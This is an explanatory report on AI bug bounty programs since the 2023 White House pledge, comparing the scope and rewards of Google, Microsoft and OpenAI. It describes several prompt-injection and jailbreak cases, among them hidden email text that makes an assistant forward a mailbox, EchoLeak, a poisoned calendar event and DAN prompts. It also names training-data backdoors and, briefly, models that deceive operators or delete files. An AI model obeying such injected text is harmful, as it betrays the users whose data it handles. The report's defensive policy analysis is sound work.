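# Bug bounties and outside vulnerability reporting for AI systems since the 2023 White House pledge

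## What did the companies promise in 2023, and how do bug bounties work?

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports of weaknesses in an organization's systems. Software companies have long used bounties to find vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let someone break a system's security rules, for example by reading another user's data. On July 21, 2023, seven companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) promised the White House that they would also reward outsiders for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promise also covered "unsafe behaviors". It is far from obvious that a bounty can handle those, because a chatbot can, for example, tell a user how to make a poison without anyone breaking into a system.

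### The fourth commitment

The promise is the fourth of eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, under the heading "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The companies accept that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. They commit either to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems in ...".

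The commitment gives companies two options, and only the first mentions unsafe behaviors. A company that takes the second has to add its AI products to a program it already runs, and the existing programs of large software companies paid mainly for conventional security weaknesses, such as stolen login tokens and leaked databases. Such a company could make its chatbot eligible, reject every report of a dangerous answer, and still have done what it promised. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, also read the commitment as allowing for existing bug bounty programs. OpenAI already had one, opened in April 2023.

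The wording of the fourth commitment seems to favor the narrow reading, though few people who heard about the pledge in the news would have expected that. The drafters placed the commitment under "Security", beside a promise to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft, and they attached no list of required subjects to the second option. The case for a broader reading is that the commitment concerns weaknesses that survive red-teaming, and the first of the eight commitments gives red teams a wide range of subjects, including help with biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. If a bounty exists to catch what the red teams miss, it should arguably cover the same subjects.

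Most people heard an even vaguer version of the promise. In the White House's press fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit only to making it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The fact sheet mentions a "robust reporting mechanism" but no bounties, prizes or unsafe behaviors. A monitored email address would arguably satisfy this commitment. The Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported a commitment to "methods for reporting vulnerabilities" and added that the commitments on outside oversight gave no details of who would hold the companies accountable.

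Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House described their promise in the same loose terms. The full text for this group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the fourth commitment word for word. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

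Even the full text lacks most of what an outsider would need to check compliance. It sets no deadline for opening a program and no minimum reward, does not define a weakness or an unsafe behavior, and does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive, pay for or fix. Anyone who scores the companies on the fourth commitment therefore has to supply part of the standard. The sixth commitment, by contrast, does require companies to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing. WilmerHale judged that the commitments as a whole are often broadly worded and have no enforcement mechanism.

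In the July text, commitments about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time (GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers). The September text instead sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. The companies intend the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

### From scope to publication

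Bug bounties build on a procedure that the security field developed for ordinary software. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes this procedure for software suppliers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies.

A program starts with a published policy. The policy sets the scope, which is the range of products and kinds of weakness the program accepts reports about. Other reports are "out of scope" and normally earn nothing. CISA advises companies to set the scope as wide as possible, because real attackers are not restrained by arbitrary boundaries. The policy also lists forbidden methods, which may include planting malware, copying or deleting data, and overloading a service. Researchers should exploit a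 weakness only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. The policy should also offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who follows the program's rules in good faith.

A researcher who finds a weakness writes a report. The best reports contain a small proof of concept (a demonstration that the weakness is real), an explanation and an assessment of the impact. The company acknowledges the report, ideally within a few business days, and begins triage, which means sorting reports by validity, severity and the team responsible.

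Company staff have to read every report, but many reports don't earn a bounty. By mid-December 2021, Meta (2021) had received around 25,000 reports that year and paid bounties on a little over 800 of them, or about one in thirty. It awarded more than $2.3 million in total, roughly $3,000 for each successful report. A report can fail because it is wrong, out of scope, or a duplicate of one that another researcher sent earlier.

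Severity largely determines how much an accepted report earns. CISA (2024) offers US federal agencies a shared bounty platform, where reports are graded from P1 to P5 and critical vulnerabilities earn more than moderate ones. Each agency decides how many systems to open to testing and how much money to put in the reward pool. Testing for rewards ends when the money or the time runs out.

The pilot for this arrangement, Hack DHS, ran in three phases at the Department of Homeland Security between December 2021 and February 2023. More than 500 researchers took part. One found a way around the security of the department's official website that could have let an attacker send messages from the department's email addresses. Bounties exist for findings like this, where the rule is clear (outsiders may not send the department's email), a researcher can demonstrate the breach, and an engineer can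 fix the flaw and test that the fix holds.

Developers then write the fix. CISA recommends that they let the researcher check it, and that they search their products for other weaknesses of the same class. Some programs pay as soon as they confirm the report in triage, and others pay only after the fix.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells those who can fix the weakness and usually publishes only after an agreed time. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT/CC coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Deployment is when the fix reaches the systems people use. A company can handle this step itself for a chatbot it runs on its own servers, but if it releases a model for download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in the week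 of the pledge, it cannot replace the copies other people already hold.

Companies and researchers often want different things from publication. CISA opposes blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, and warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since an attacker may discover the same weakness independently. But many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run their bounties, and these platforms typically give them a right of non-disclosure. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a study by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, reported this finding and argues that the platforms' business models also tend to favor companies in decisions about publication. A company can therefore pay for a report and never tell the public about the problem, even if it leaves the problem unfixed.

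### Unpaid disclosure and commissioned red-teaming

A vulnerability disclosure program works in much the same way as a bug bounty, with a channel and rules for receiving reports from outsiders, but it does not pay for them. CISA treats the disclosure policy as the foundation and a bounty as an optional way to encourage people to use it. A 2020 US federal directive likewise requires civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy but, as CISA notes, does not require them to pay anyone. This distinction matters for the 2023 pledge because an unpaid disclosure program would satisfy the commitment as the White House fact sheets describe it, while in the full text the companies promise rewards or a place in a bounty program.

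In commissioned red-teaming, the company selects the testers, often gives them access before release, and pays for their time whether or not they find anything. An open bounty pays for results, usually on a product already in public use, and the company does not know in advance who will take part. The main attraction of bounties for AI is that a hobbyist with an unusual idea may find a flaw that a hired specialist did not think to look for.

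CISA also lets agencies run private bounties for a small number of vetted researchers, which in practice look much like commissioned testing. Official usage of these terms is loose too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a 2020 White House budget office memorandum counts open disclosure policies, bug bounties and private penetration testing (hired attempts to break into a system) as parts of a federal disclosure program.

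### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and content issues

Language models introduced a kind of attack that uses words instead of code. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might give the same instructions when a user asks for them as dialogue in a thriller. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests.

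Prompt injection exploits the way developers build applications on top of models. The application combines the developer's instructions with other text, such as a customer's question or a web page, and passes all of it to the model. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. For example, a customer might tell a shop's assistant to ignore its orders and print its confidential setup text. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. A stranger could send an email with white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the recipient's latest messages to an outside address. When the recipient asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, it might also forward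 the messages.

Specialists disagree about how these terms fit together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a common reference. In a post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition wrongly classified jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection. He also quoted that edition's conclusion that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for either direct or indirect attacks. This is a problem for a procedure in which a valid report is supposed to lead to a fix.

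The dispute over labels matters in practice because the victims differ. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text that the developer wanted to withhold, but doesn't affect any other user's account. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider gets into someone else's account, much as in a conventional break-in. Google (2023) made roughly this distinction in the criteria for AI reports that it published in October 2023. It accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. It excluded jailbreaks and false statements that users produce in their "own session", which it classed as content issues.

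Companies use "content issue" for harmful, false or offensive model output that crosses no security boundary, such as a chatbot inventing a criminal record for a real person. The definition does not depend on how serious the output is. A rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent are both content issues if users obtain them in their own sessions. Direct prompt injection can be either a content issue or a security issue. Google accepted reports about extracting an application's hidden instructions only when those instructions contained sensitive information.

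### Bounties for flaws outside security

The "unsafe behaviors" in the 2023 pledge fit better under the broader term "flaw," which means any condition or behavior that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. Several companies had paid for reports of such flaws before the pledge.

Facebook opened its Data Abuse Bounty in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. Greene (2018) explained in *Data Abuse Bounty* that the company would pay people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an app was passing on data for sale, theft, scams or political influence. An app could do this with access its users had granted, so a report might not involve a security bug. Facebook set no maximum reward and promised to base payments on impact, as in its security program, where the most serious reports had earned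 as much as $40,000. Kenway and colleagues list other cases, including a Rockstar Games program for reporting systematic errors in the algorithms that flag cheating players.

Twitter's 2021 competition came closest to a bug bounty for AI. The company's image-cropping algorithm predicted which part of a picture people would want to see first, and in May 2021 the company published its own findings of racial and gender bias in it. Twitter then shared the code and invited outsiders to look for further harms, in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition (Twitter, 2021). Entries were open from July 30 to August 6, and the company announced the winners at a workshop during the DEF CON hacker conference.

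Twitter awarded five prizes totaling $7,000 (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021). Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500. He showed that the algorithm could amplify real-world biases and social expectations of beauty, according to The Next Web (2021).

The hardest part was deciding what a harm was worth. Security teams have established severity scales, but Rumman Chowdhury, who led the contest at Twitter, told Tech Brew that while there was plenty of research on types of harm and bias, very little of it broke them down into separate items and put a value on each. Her team had to build its own rubric, based on the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users it affected. Four judges then graded the entries. This process is manageable for a week-long contest covering one algorithm with one function, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose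 chatbot, which can go wrong on any subject, all year round.

Kenway and colleagues found no settled best practice for such programs and warned that a company needs "digestive systems" to prioritize, assess and act on reports of algorithmic harm. Later organizers mostly kept to the contest format. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten bias bounties, with $10,000 in prizes for the first.

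Twitter also kept its contest separate from its permanent security bounty. The information security department did not run the contest, and the scope of the security program did not change. Twitter warned in the rules that it would close any bias report sent to the security program as "Not Applicable". Two years later, a company could have chosen the second option in the White House text and treated reports of unsafe behavior the same way.

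## Which AI flaws do Google and Microsoft pay for?

Google and Microsoft, which already ran large bounty programs, both took the second option in the White House text and extended their bounties to AI products in October 2023. Both pay mainly for attacks that use an AI system to reach another person's account or data, and neither pays users for getting a chatbot to produce something harmful in their own sessions. Their rules differ on stolen models, poisoned training data and leaked setup instructions. Microsoft's security team accepts reports of content issues without paying for them, while Google sends people to the feedback button in the product.

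### Google's criteria of October 2023

Google (2023) presented its criteria for AI reports as part of its work on the White House commitments and placed them in a program for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Engineers can fix the loophole behind a security vulnerability, but an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so the company tries to stop people from exploiting it at scale. For example, Google would pay for a technique that gets enough fake reviews past its defenses to change a listing's rating on Google Maps, but not for a report that one particular business has fake reviews.

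Dangerous chatbot answers look a lot like an abuse risk in this sense, because a model that can explain chemistry can also explain poisons. Yet Google excludes all jailbreaks from its bounties, even universal ones. The Maps example suggests it could instead pay for techniques that defeat a chatbot's safeguards across many requests and ignore reports of a single bad answer.

Google sorted attacks on AI into five categories and set conditions for each. Among prompt attacks, it accepted hidden injections that change a victim's account and injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect other users. An example of the second kind would be hidden text in a complaint that makes a moderation tool suspend an innocent person's account.

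Training data extraction is possible because models memorize some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. A report was eligible for a reward if the recovered text contained sensitive information that was not public, such as a private medical letter, but not if the text was an encyclopedia article.

Model manipulation covers two kinds of sabotage. An attacker may plant a backdoor, so that a particular input reliably sets off behavior the attacker chose in advance, or may tamper with the training data to steer the model's answers in other people's sessions. Google accepted reports of both, but only where the model's output changes a victim's account or data. On a literal reading, this condition would exclude a report that someone had poisoned the training data to make a chatbot recommend dangerous drug doses, because thousands of people could get bad advice without any change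 to their accounts or data.

In adversarial perturbation, an attacker alters an input so that the model gives a badly wrong output. Google paid for reports of this flaw if an attacker could reliably use it to fool a security control and take advantage of the mistake, for example by getting malware past an AI-based scanner. A report that a model labeled an altered photo of a cat as a toaster was out of scope if nobody could use the mistake to cause harm.

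For model theft, the attacker had to extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. An approximate copy did not count.

Google also excluded copyright complaints, issues it already knew about, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible. Its example of the last was a chatbot that answers a harmful question when the answer is already online. Researchers could still submit anything else that clearly met the program's general standard for a security or abuse issue.

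These criteria were still in force in March 2025. Google set the reward for an abuse report using a grid of probability and impact. A report that scored high on both earned up to $13,337, medium on both earned $1,337, and low on both earned only a credit in Google's hall of fame. Impact depended on possible privacy violations, financial loss and "other user harm", and on how many people were at risk. Probability was lower if, for instance, the attacker needed access to the victim's device. Crouse (2023) reported in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities* that Google's wider reward program paid up to $31,337.

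Rumman Chowdhury's team at Twitter had found no ready-made way to price harms outside security. Google's grid provided one, at least for harms caused by abuse of Google's features, and the company could in principle have used the same grid for dangerous answers.

### Google's separate AI program

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI reports out of the abuse program and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes the new program as a single set of rules and reward tables covering both security and abuse. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two Google security engineering managers, conceded that under the old arrangement "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

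Google counts an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary login bug on a chatbot's website would therefore belong in another program. Researchers must verify their own reports and explain the threat in plain language.

Google's program has eight categories, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6 (the letters apparently stand for security and abuse). S1, the most serious, covers "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. OODA Loop's *googles ai bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k* gives a real example, in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights in someone's home.

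SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the other kinds of attack that qualify:

- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- extracting a model's parameters
- persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, for instance by planting false instructions that the assistant carries into later conversations
- other attacks that lead to the exfiltration (unauthorized removal) of data
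- switching on server-side features without authorization
- persistently denying service to users
- helping with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), if the attacker can plant lasting content on a Google-branded site where other users see it without a warning that a user wrote it

The 2023 criteria listed prompt injections only if they changed the victim's account or affected a decision about users. Injections that only read private data and passed it to a stranger were not listed, although researchers could submit them under the general standard. They now have their own category and one of the highest rewards.

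Rewards also depend on the product. The flagship tier includes AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes the developer tool AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a third tier. A rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and $10,000 in the third. Phishing and model theft earn up to $5,000, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025). Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000.

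Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend). OODA Loop misread this and told its readers that Google was offering up to $30,000 for finding these three things.

The exclusion of "prompt injections" is confusing because the poisoned calendar event was itself an indirect prompt injection. Google probably does not pay for an injection alone. A researcher who only gets a model to ignore its instructions would earn no reward. If the model then opens a stranger's shutters, the researcher could report a rogue action. Direct prompt injection by a user would usually earn nothing, because it harms no one else.

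How Google treats alignment issues matters more for the promise about unsafe behaviors. Google groups them with content issues and asks people to report them through the product's feedback function, which records the model version and context that its safety teams need. Google defines "rogue actions" as attacks, so the category doesn't cover models that go wrong by themselves. If an assistant deleted a user's files because it misjudged a request, the report would probably count as an alignment issue and earn nothing, even though the damage could be the same as in a rogue action.

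The changes Google announced in 2026 concern other programs. In the spring it revised the Android and Chrome bounties and cut some rewards in both, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The Chrome bounty overlaps with AI because it gained categories for problems in AI features in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* describes the agents involved, which can browse websites and make purchases for a user and might obey instructions hidden in a web page. In October 2026 Google also paused its bounty for open-source software because of a flood of AI submissions, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

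### How Microsoft rates severity

Microsoft began by extending its "bug bar" to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023). The bug bar is the set of definitions that staff at the Microsoft Security Response Center use to decide how serious a report is. The rating determines whether researchers get paid and how much.

The current version divides AI vulnerabilities into two families. "Inference manipulation" means changing a model's response to a request without changing the model. It includes prompt injection and input perturbation, which is roughly what Google called adversarial perturbation. Microsoft rates both by their effect. A vulnerability is critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to do something, such as click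 a link, it is rated important, one step lower. Staff also consider how easy the attack is to carry out. The definitions don't include how clever the prompt is, so a crude prompt gets the same rating as an elaborate one with the same effect.

The second family, "inferential information disclosure", covers secrets that an attacker works out by questioning the model. Here the rating depends on how confidential the information is.

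| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown details of a record in the training data (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole record from the training data (reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of sensitive records (property inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
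| The model's architecture or weights (model theft) | Critical | Important | Low |
| What other users typed into the model (input extraction) | Important | Low | Low |

The attacker must be sufficiently confident or accurate. A guess that someone's medical record was probably in the training data would not be enough.

This table is more detailed than Google's 2023 criteria, which had one category for training data and a yes-or-no test of whether the information was sensitive. Google also treated "membership inference" as another name for extracting text word for word. Microsoft is right to separate the two, because learning that a person's file was in a hospital's training data reveals something about that person, but much less than reading the file.

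Some of the ratings are harder to explain. Microsoft rates a vulnerability as important if an attacker can question a model until it reveals another user's confidential input, but as critical if the attacker can get the same text through a prompt injection that requires no action by the victim. Model theft is the only critical entry in the table, so Microsoft rates the loss of its own confidential model through questioning above the loss of its users' confidential inputs by the same method.

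The companies also disagree about system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer uses to set up an application. Google accepted the extraction of system prompts as a vulnerability when they contained sensitive information, but Microsoft does not, even in that case. A developer who follows Microsoft's approach has to assume that users will read the system prompt, and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

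### Microsoft's Copilot bounty

Microsoft opened its AI bounty on October 12, 2023, starting with the AI features of Bing search. Microsoft (2023) had first run an AI security research challenge for invited researchers. The bounty paid from $2,000 to $15,000. Microsoft added moderate-severity flaws to the program on February 6, 2025, according to the revision history in its *Copilot Bounty Program*. Search Engine Journal therefore seems to have been mistaken in describing the original minimum as the reward for a moderate flaw.

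In April 2024 Microsoft updated the program's scope to Microsoft Copilot, its AI assistant, and in November 2024 it raised the rewards. In February 2025 it began to accept moderate flaws, added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, and gave the program its present name. Rewards now range from $100 to $30,000, and Microsoft can pay more at its discretion.

Microsoft's $30,000 maximum applies to critical cases of code injection and of "deserialization of untrusted data", in which a program rebuilds an object from data that an attacker has tampered with. Both are conventional software vulnerabilities found in an AI product, so the maximum is a misleading measure of what Microsoft pays for AI flaws. The two families of vulnerability specific to AI are in the lowest band, at $8,000 for a critical vulnerability, $4,000 for an important one and $1,000 for a moderate one. Cross-site scripting, a familiar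 way of planting hostile code in a web page, earns the same amounts. Google's main figure of $20,000, by contrast, is for attacks in which the AI system plays an integral part.

An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount, so the $100 minimum is for an incomplete report of a moderate flaw in the lowest price band. In October 2026, Microsoft revised the reward section to refer researchers to a separate page on what a complete report requires. The other 2026 revision, in April, changed the instructions for getting started.

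Microsoft lists several kinds of report that typically earn no bounty, including prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to leak the system prompt, and cases where a model only appears to run a user's code. The last exclusion probably saves the company a lot of work, because a chatbot can print a convincing list of files from a server it has never had access to, and an inexperienced researcher may mistake this for a break-in.

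Another exclusion, which could matter much more, says Microsoft may decline to pay for patterns or categories of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This makes sense for ordinary software, where a company that is already replacing a faulty component does not want to pay for every bug in it. But prompt injection has no complete solution, so a company that takes it seriously will always be investigating broad mitigations. Under a strict reading, Microsoft could therefore refuse to pay for nearly any prompt injection. Its critical and important ratings for prompt injection suggest that it does not intend to use the clause this way, but it reserves the right to reject reports at its sole discretion, so researchers have to rely on its judgment.

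In September 2025 Microsoft also removed "model manipulation" from its list of rewards, to match its severity classification. Neither family in the current classification covers poisoned training data. Google's 2023 criteria covered it, but only if the result changed a victim's account or data.

The Copilot bounty covers the consumer assistant, which researchers must test with a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version built into Outlook, Word and Teams, had a separate bounty from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event called Zero Day Quest. Microsoft offered them $250 to $30,000 for critical and important vulnerabilities only, and again at most $8,000 for those in the AI families. Anyone else who finds a flaw in the workplace version must seek a reward through Microsoft's other programs or its Standard Award Policy, under which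 Microsoft may still pay for a report outside a particular bounty's scope.

### Microsoft's table of content issues

In July 2024 Andrew Paverd of Microsoft still described the AI bug bar as focused on security issues "at the moment", in The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024). The classification now has a separate table for harmful content, with eleven categories:

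- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm
- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- inciting violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse

Microsoft gives these issues no severity rating and classes each one only as in scope or out of scope for investigation. The decision depends on context, including how deep the model's response goes, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. It also depends on the product, because Microsoft concentrates on finished public services and on AI built into its products. Microsoft's Security Response Center accepts no reports of child sexual abuse material and sends people to other channels.

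Some of the definitions narrow the scope further. Content about chemical or nuclear weapons has to contain information not readily available to the public. "Malicious uses" covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm. These tests are sensible but hard for an outside researcher to meet, because the researcher has to show that a recipe works or that it cannot easily be found elsewhere. False information falls under "information integrity" only if it was "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, there may be no such intent on the part of either the chatbot or the user who asked.

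The fairness category is broader. It covers biased outcomes and worse service for particular groups, whether in a system's behavior or its text. Much of what Twitter rewarded in its 2021 contest would fit in it.

None of Microsoft's eleven categories clearly describes a model that deceives its operator or works around a restriction without a user asking it to. Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive and it welcomes reports about safety and societal harm, so it might accept such a report. But a researcher would have little idea what evidence to provide.

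The Copilot bounty does not pay for content issues. Microsoft lists them among the exclusions, and they would also fail the program's main requirement, a severity rating of moderate or higher. Researchers can still report them through the same portal as security issues by selecting "AI derived harm" as the type of impact, and may receive public acknowledgement if a report leads to a fix. This is close to a vulnerability disclosure program for harmful content, with a reporting channel and published categories but no payment. Microsoft's security staff therefore do some of the sorting that Google leaves to in-product feedback.

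### One mailbox under both rulebooks

In the earlier example of a stranger's email with hidden instructions, the recipient's AI assistant might forward the whole mailbox when asked to summarize the day's messages.

At Google, a report of the message theft could earn up to $15,000 because Gmail is a flagship product. The researcher could also argue that the attack is a rogue action, which earns up to $20,000, because the assistant sent mail from the victim's account without permission. Researchers don't have to choose the right label, since a single panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward available under the security and abuse tables.

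Microsoft's severity rating would depend on what the victim has to do. The vulnerability is critical if the assistant forwards the mail without any click, and important if the victim first has to approve a message or follow a link. In the bounty for the consumer version of Copilot, a complete report classed as inference manipulation would earn $8,000 for a critical vulnerability or $4,000 for an important one. Microsoft might instead class the attack as information disclosure, which pays $12,000 or $6,000. If a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest single award. Google's maximum is higher than any of these amounts. In the 2026 event for the workplace version of Copilot, both types of vulnerability earned at most $8,000.

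Microsoft does not appear to lower a vulnerability's rating because the victim has to use the assistant in an ordinary way, such as by asking for a summary. This is reasonable, because people cannot be expected to protect themselves by never using the product. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email and later receive confidential information from the files and messages that the employee's Copilot could read. The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to draw on the email. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

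EchoLeak also fits the normal bug bounty procedure well, because Microsoft could close the path the data left by. It did not need to make Copilot immune to every hidden instruction, which nobody knows how to do.

Now suppose the recipient jailbreaks the same assistant, with no stranger involved, and gets detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Google would not pay a reward and would ask the user to report the problem through the product. Microsoft would not pay either, because the prompt affected only the user who typed it. Microsoft might still investigate the answer under its category for chemical and biological harm if the instructions contained information that the public cannot readily find.

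Reporting a way to steal one person's mail can earn thousands of dollars, but getting a model to produce a working recipe for a weapon that could kill many people earns nothing from either company. The rules are consistent, because payment depends on whether the attacker crossed a boundary between users. But a company could apply Microsoft's severity scale perfectly and still learn very little about the most dangerous information its model will give people.

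In a third version of the case, which falls between the other two, the stranger's hidden text instructs the assistant to give the recipient a false bank account number for paying a supplier. The harm comes from the recipient believing the answer, since no data leaves the mailbox and no setting changes. Google's 2023 criteria might have covered this as an injection that affects a decision, though the decision here is the victim's own. Microsoft's classification mentions attacks that influence the generated output, but its critical and important ratings for prompt injection require stolen data or privileged actions. Microsoft's bounty also requires a "security impact" on someone other than the attacker, and a researcher could reasonably argue that losing money to a fraudster is one. The boundary between content and security becomes harder to apply once outsiders can influence a model's answers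 to someone else.

### What a stolen model is worth

The companies also value model theft differently. In 2023 Google wrote that it placed "a high priority on protecting" the intellectual property in its models. Two years later it offered at most $5,000 for reports of model theft, the same as for phishing and a quarter of its maximum for a rogue action in a flagship product. Microsoft rates theft of a confidential model as critical, the same rating it gives a prompt injection that steals a user's data without a click. Its Copilot bounty would pay $8,000 for a complete report of a flaw with that rating.

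Google and Microsoft also define model theft differently. Google's 2023 criteria required extracting the exact architecture or weights. Microsoft's example is an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses. Google's criteria would have excluded that copy because the attacker never sees the original weights. Microsoft's definition is closer to what a thief would care about, which is whether the copy does the same job, but Google's is easier to check because it requires an exact match rather than a judgment about how similar two models are.

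Both rewards are far less than a leading model would be worth to a competitor, so money alone is unlikely to persuade someone who has already stolen one to report it. The rewards make more sense as payment for researchers who find a way to extract a model and stop before extracting all of it.

Microsoft's higher reward may also apply to fewer models than the severity table suggests. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A researcher who found a way to extract one of those models through Copilot might have to report it to OpenAI's program, which has different rules and rewards.

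## How did OpenAI come to reward safety reports?

OpenAI's first bounty, like Google's and Microsoft's, paid for security vulnerabilities and excluded reports about what a model says. In March 2026 the company opened a second public program for safety problems. Its rewards are much lower, and it still excludes jailbreaks. But its rules, as worded, allow OpenAI to pay for reports of harmful actions by an AI system even when no attacker caused them.

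### The security bounty of April 2023

On April 11, 2023, three months before the White House pledge, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd. It paid from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Most researchers could expect far less than $20,000. GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program* lists four grades, from $200–$500 for the least serious flaws (P4) to $2,000–$6,500 for the most serious (P1).

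The program covered ChatGPT, its logins and subscriptions, and the plugins OpenAI had written for it. Researchers could also report ways to query private models, or company data exposed through outside services such as Google Workspace and Notion. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within a day, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). The average reward was $1,287.50, though most were between $200 and $300 and one was $6,500.

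OpenAI was blunt about what it would not pay for. The rules, which BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduces, put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope". OpenAI gave examples:

- jailbreaks, such as the widely shared "DAN" prompts
- getting the model to say bad things, or to explain how to do them
- getting the model to write malicious code
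- getting the model to pretend to reveal secrets, or to pretend to be a computer running code

The one exception was content with an additional, "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. For example, a report that ChatGPT had produced a working password to one of OpenAI's servers could qualify, because the researcher could show that the password worked, but a report of an invented password would earn nothing.

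OpenAI argued that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and it asked people to report them through a different form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. It offered no money for these reports. One user of OpenAI's community forum complained, in *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, that people who sent comprehensive reports would probably never hear back, and suggested standard replies such as "duplicate". This is a single complaint, but it concerns a basic step in the procedure that CISA recommends. ChatGPT users can now also report a conversation inside the product. OpenAI tells them to tap the thumbs-down button under a message and select "Safety or Legal concern", a process much like Google's feedback route.

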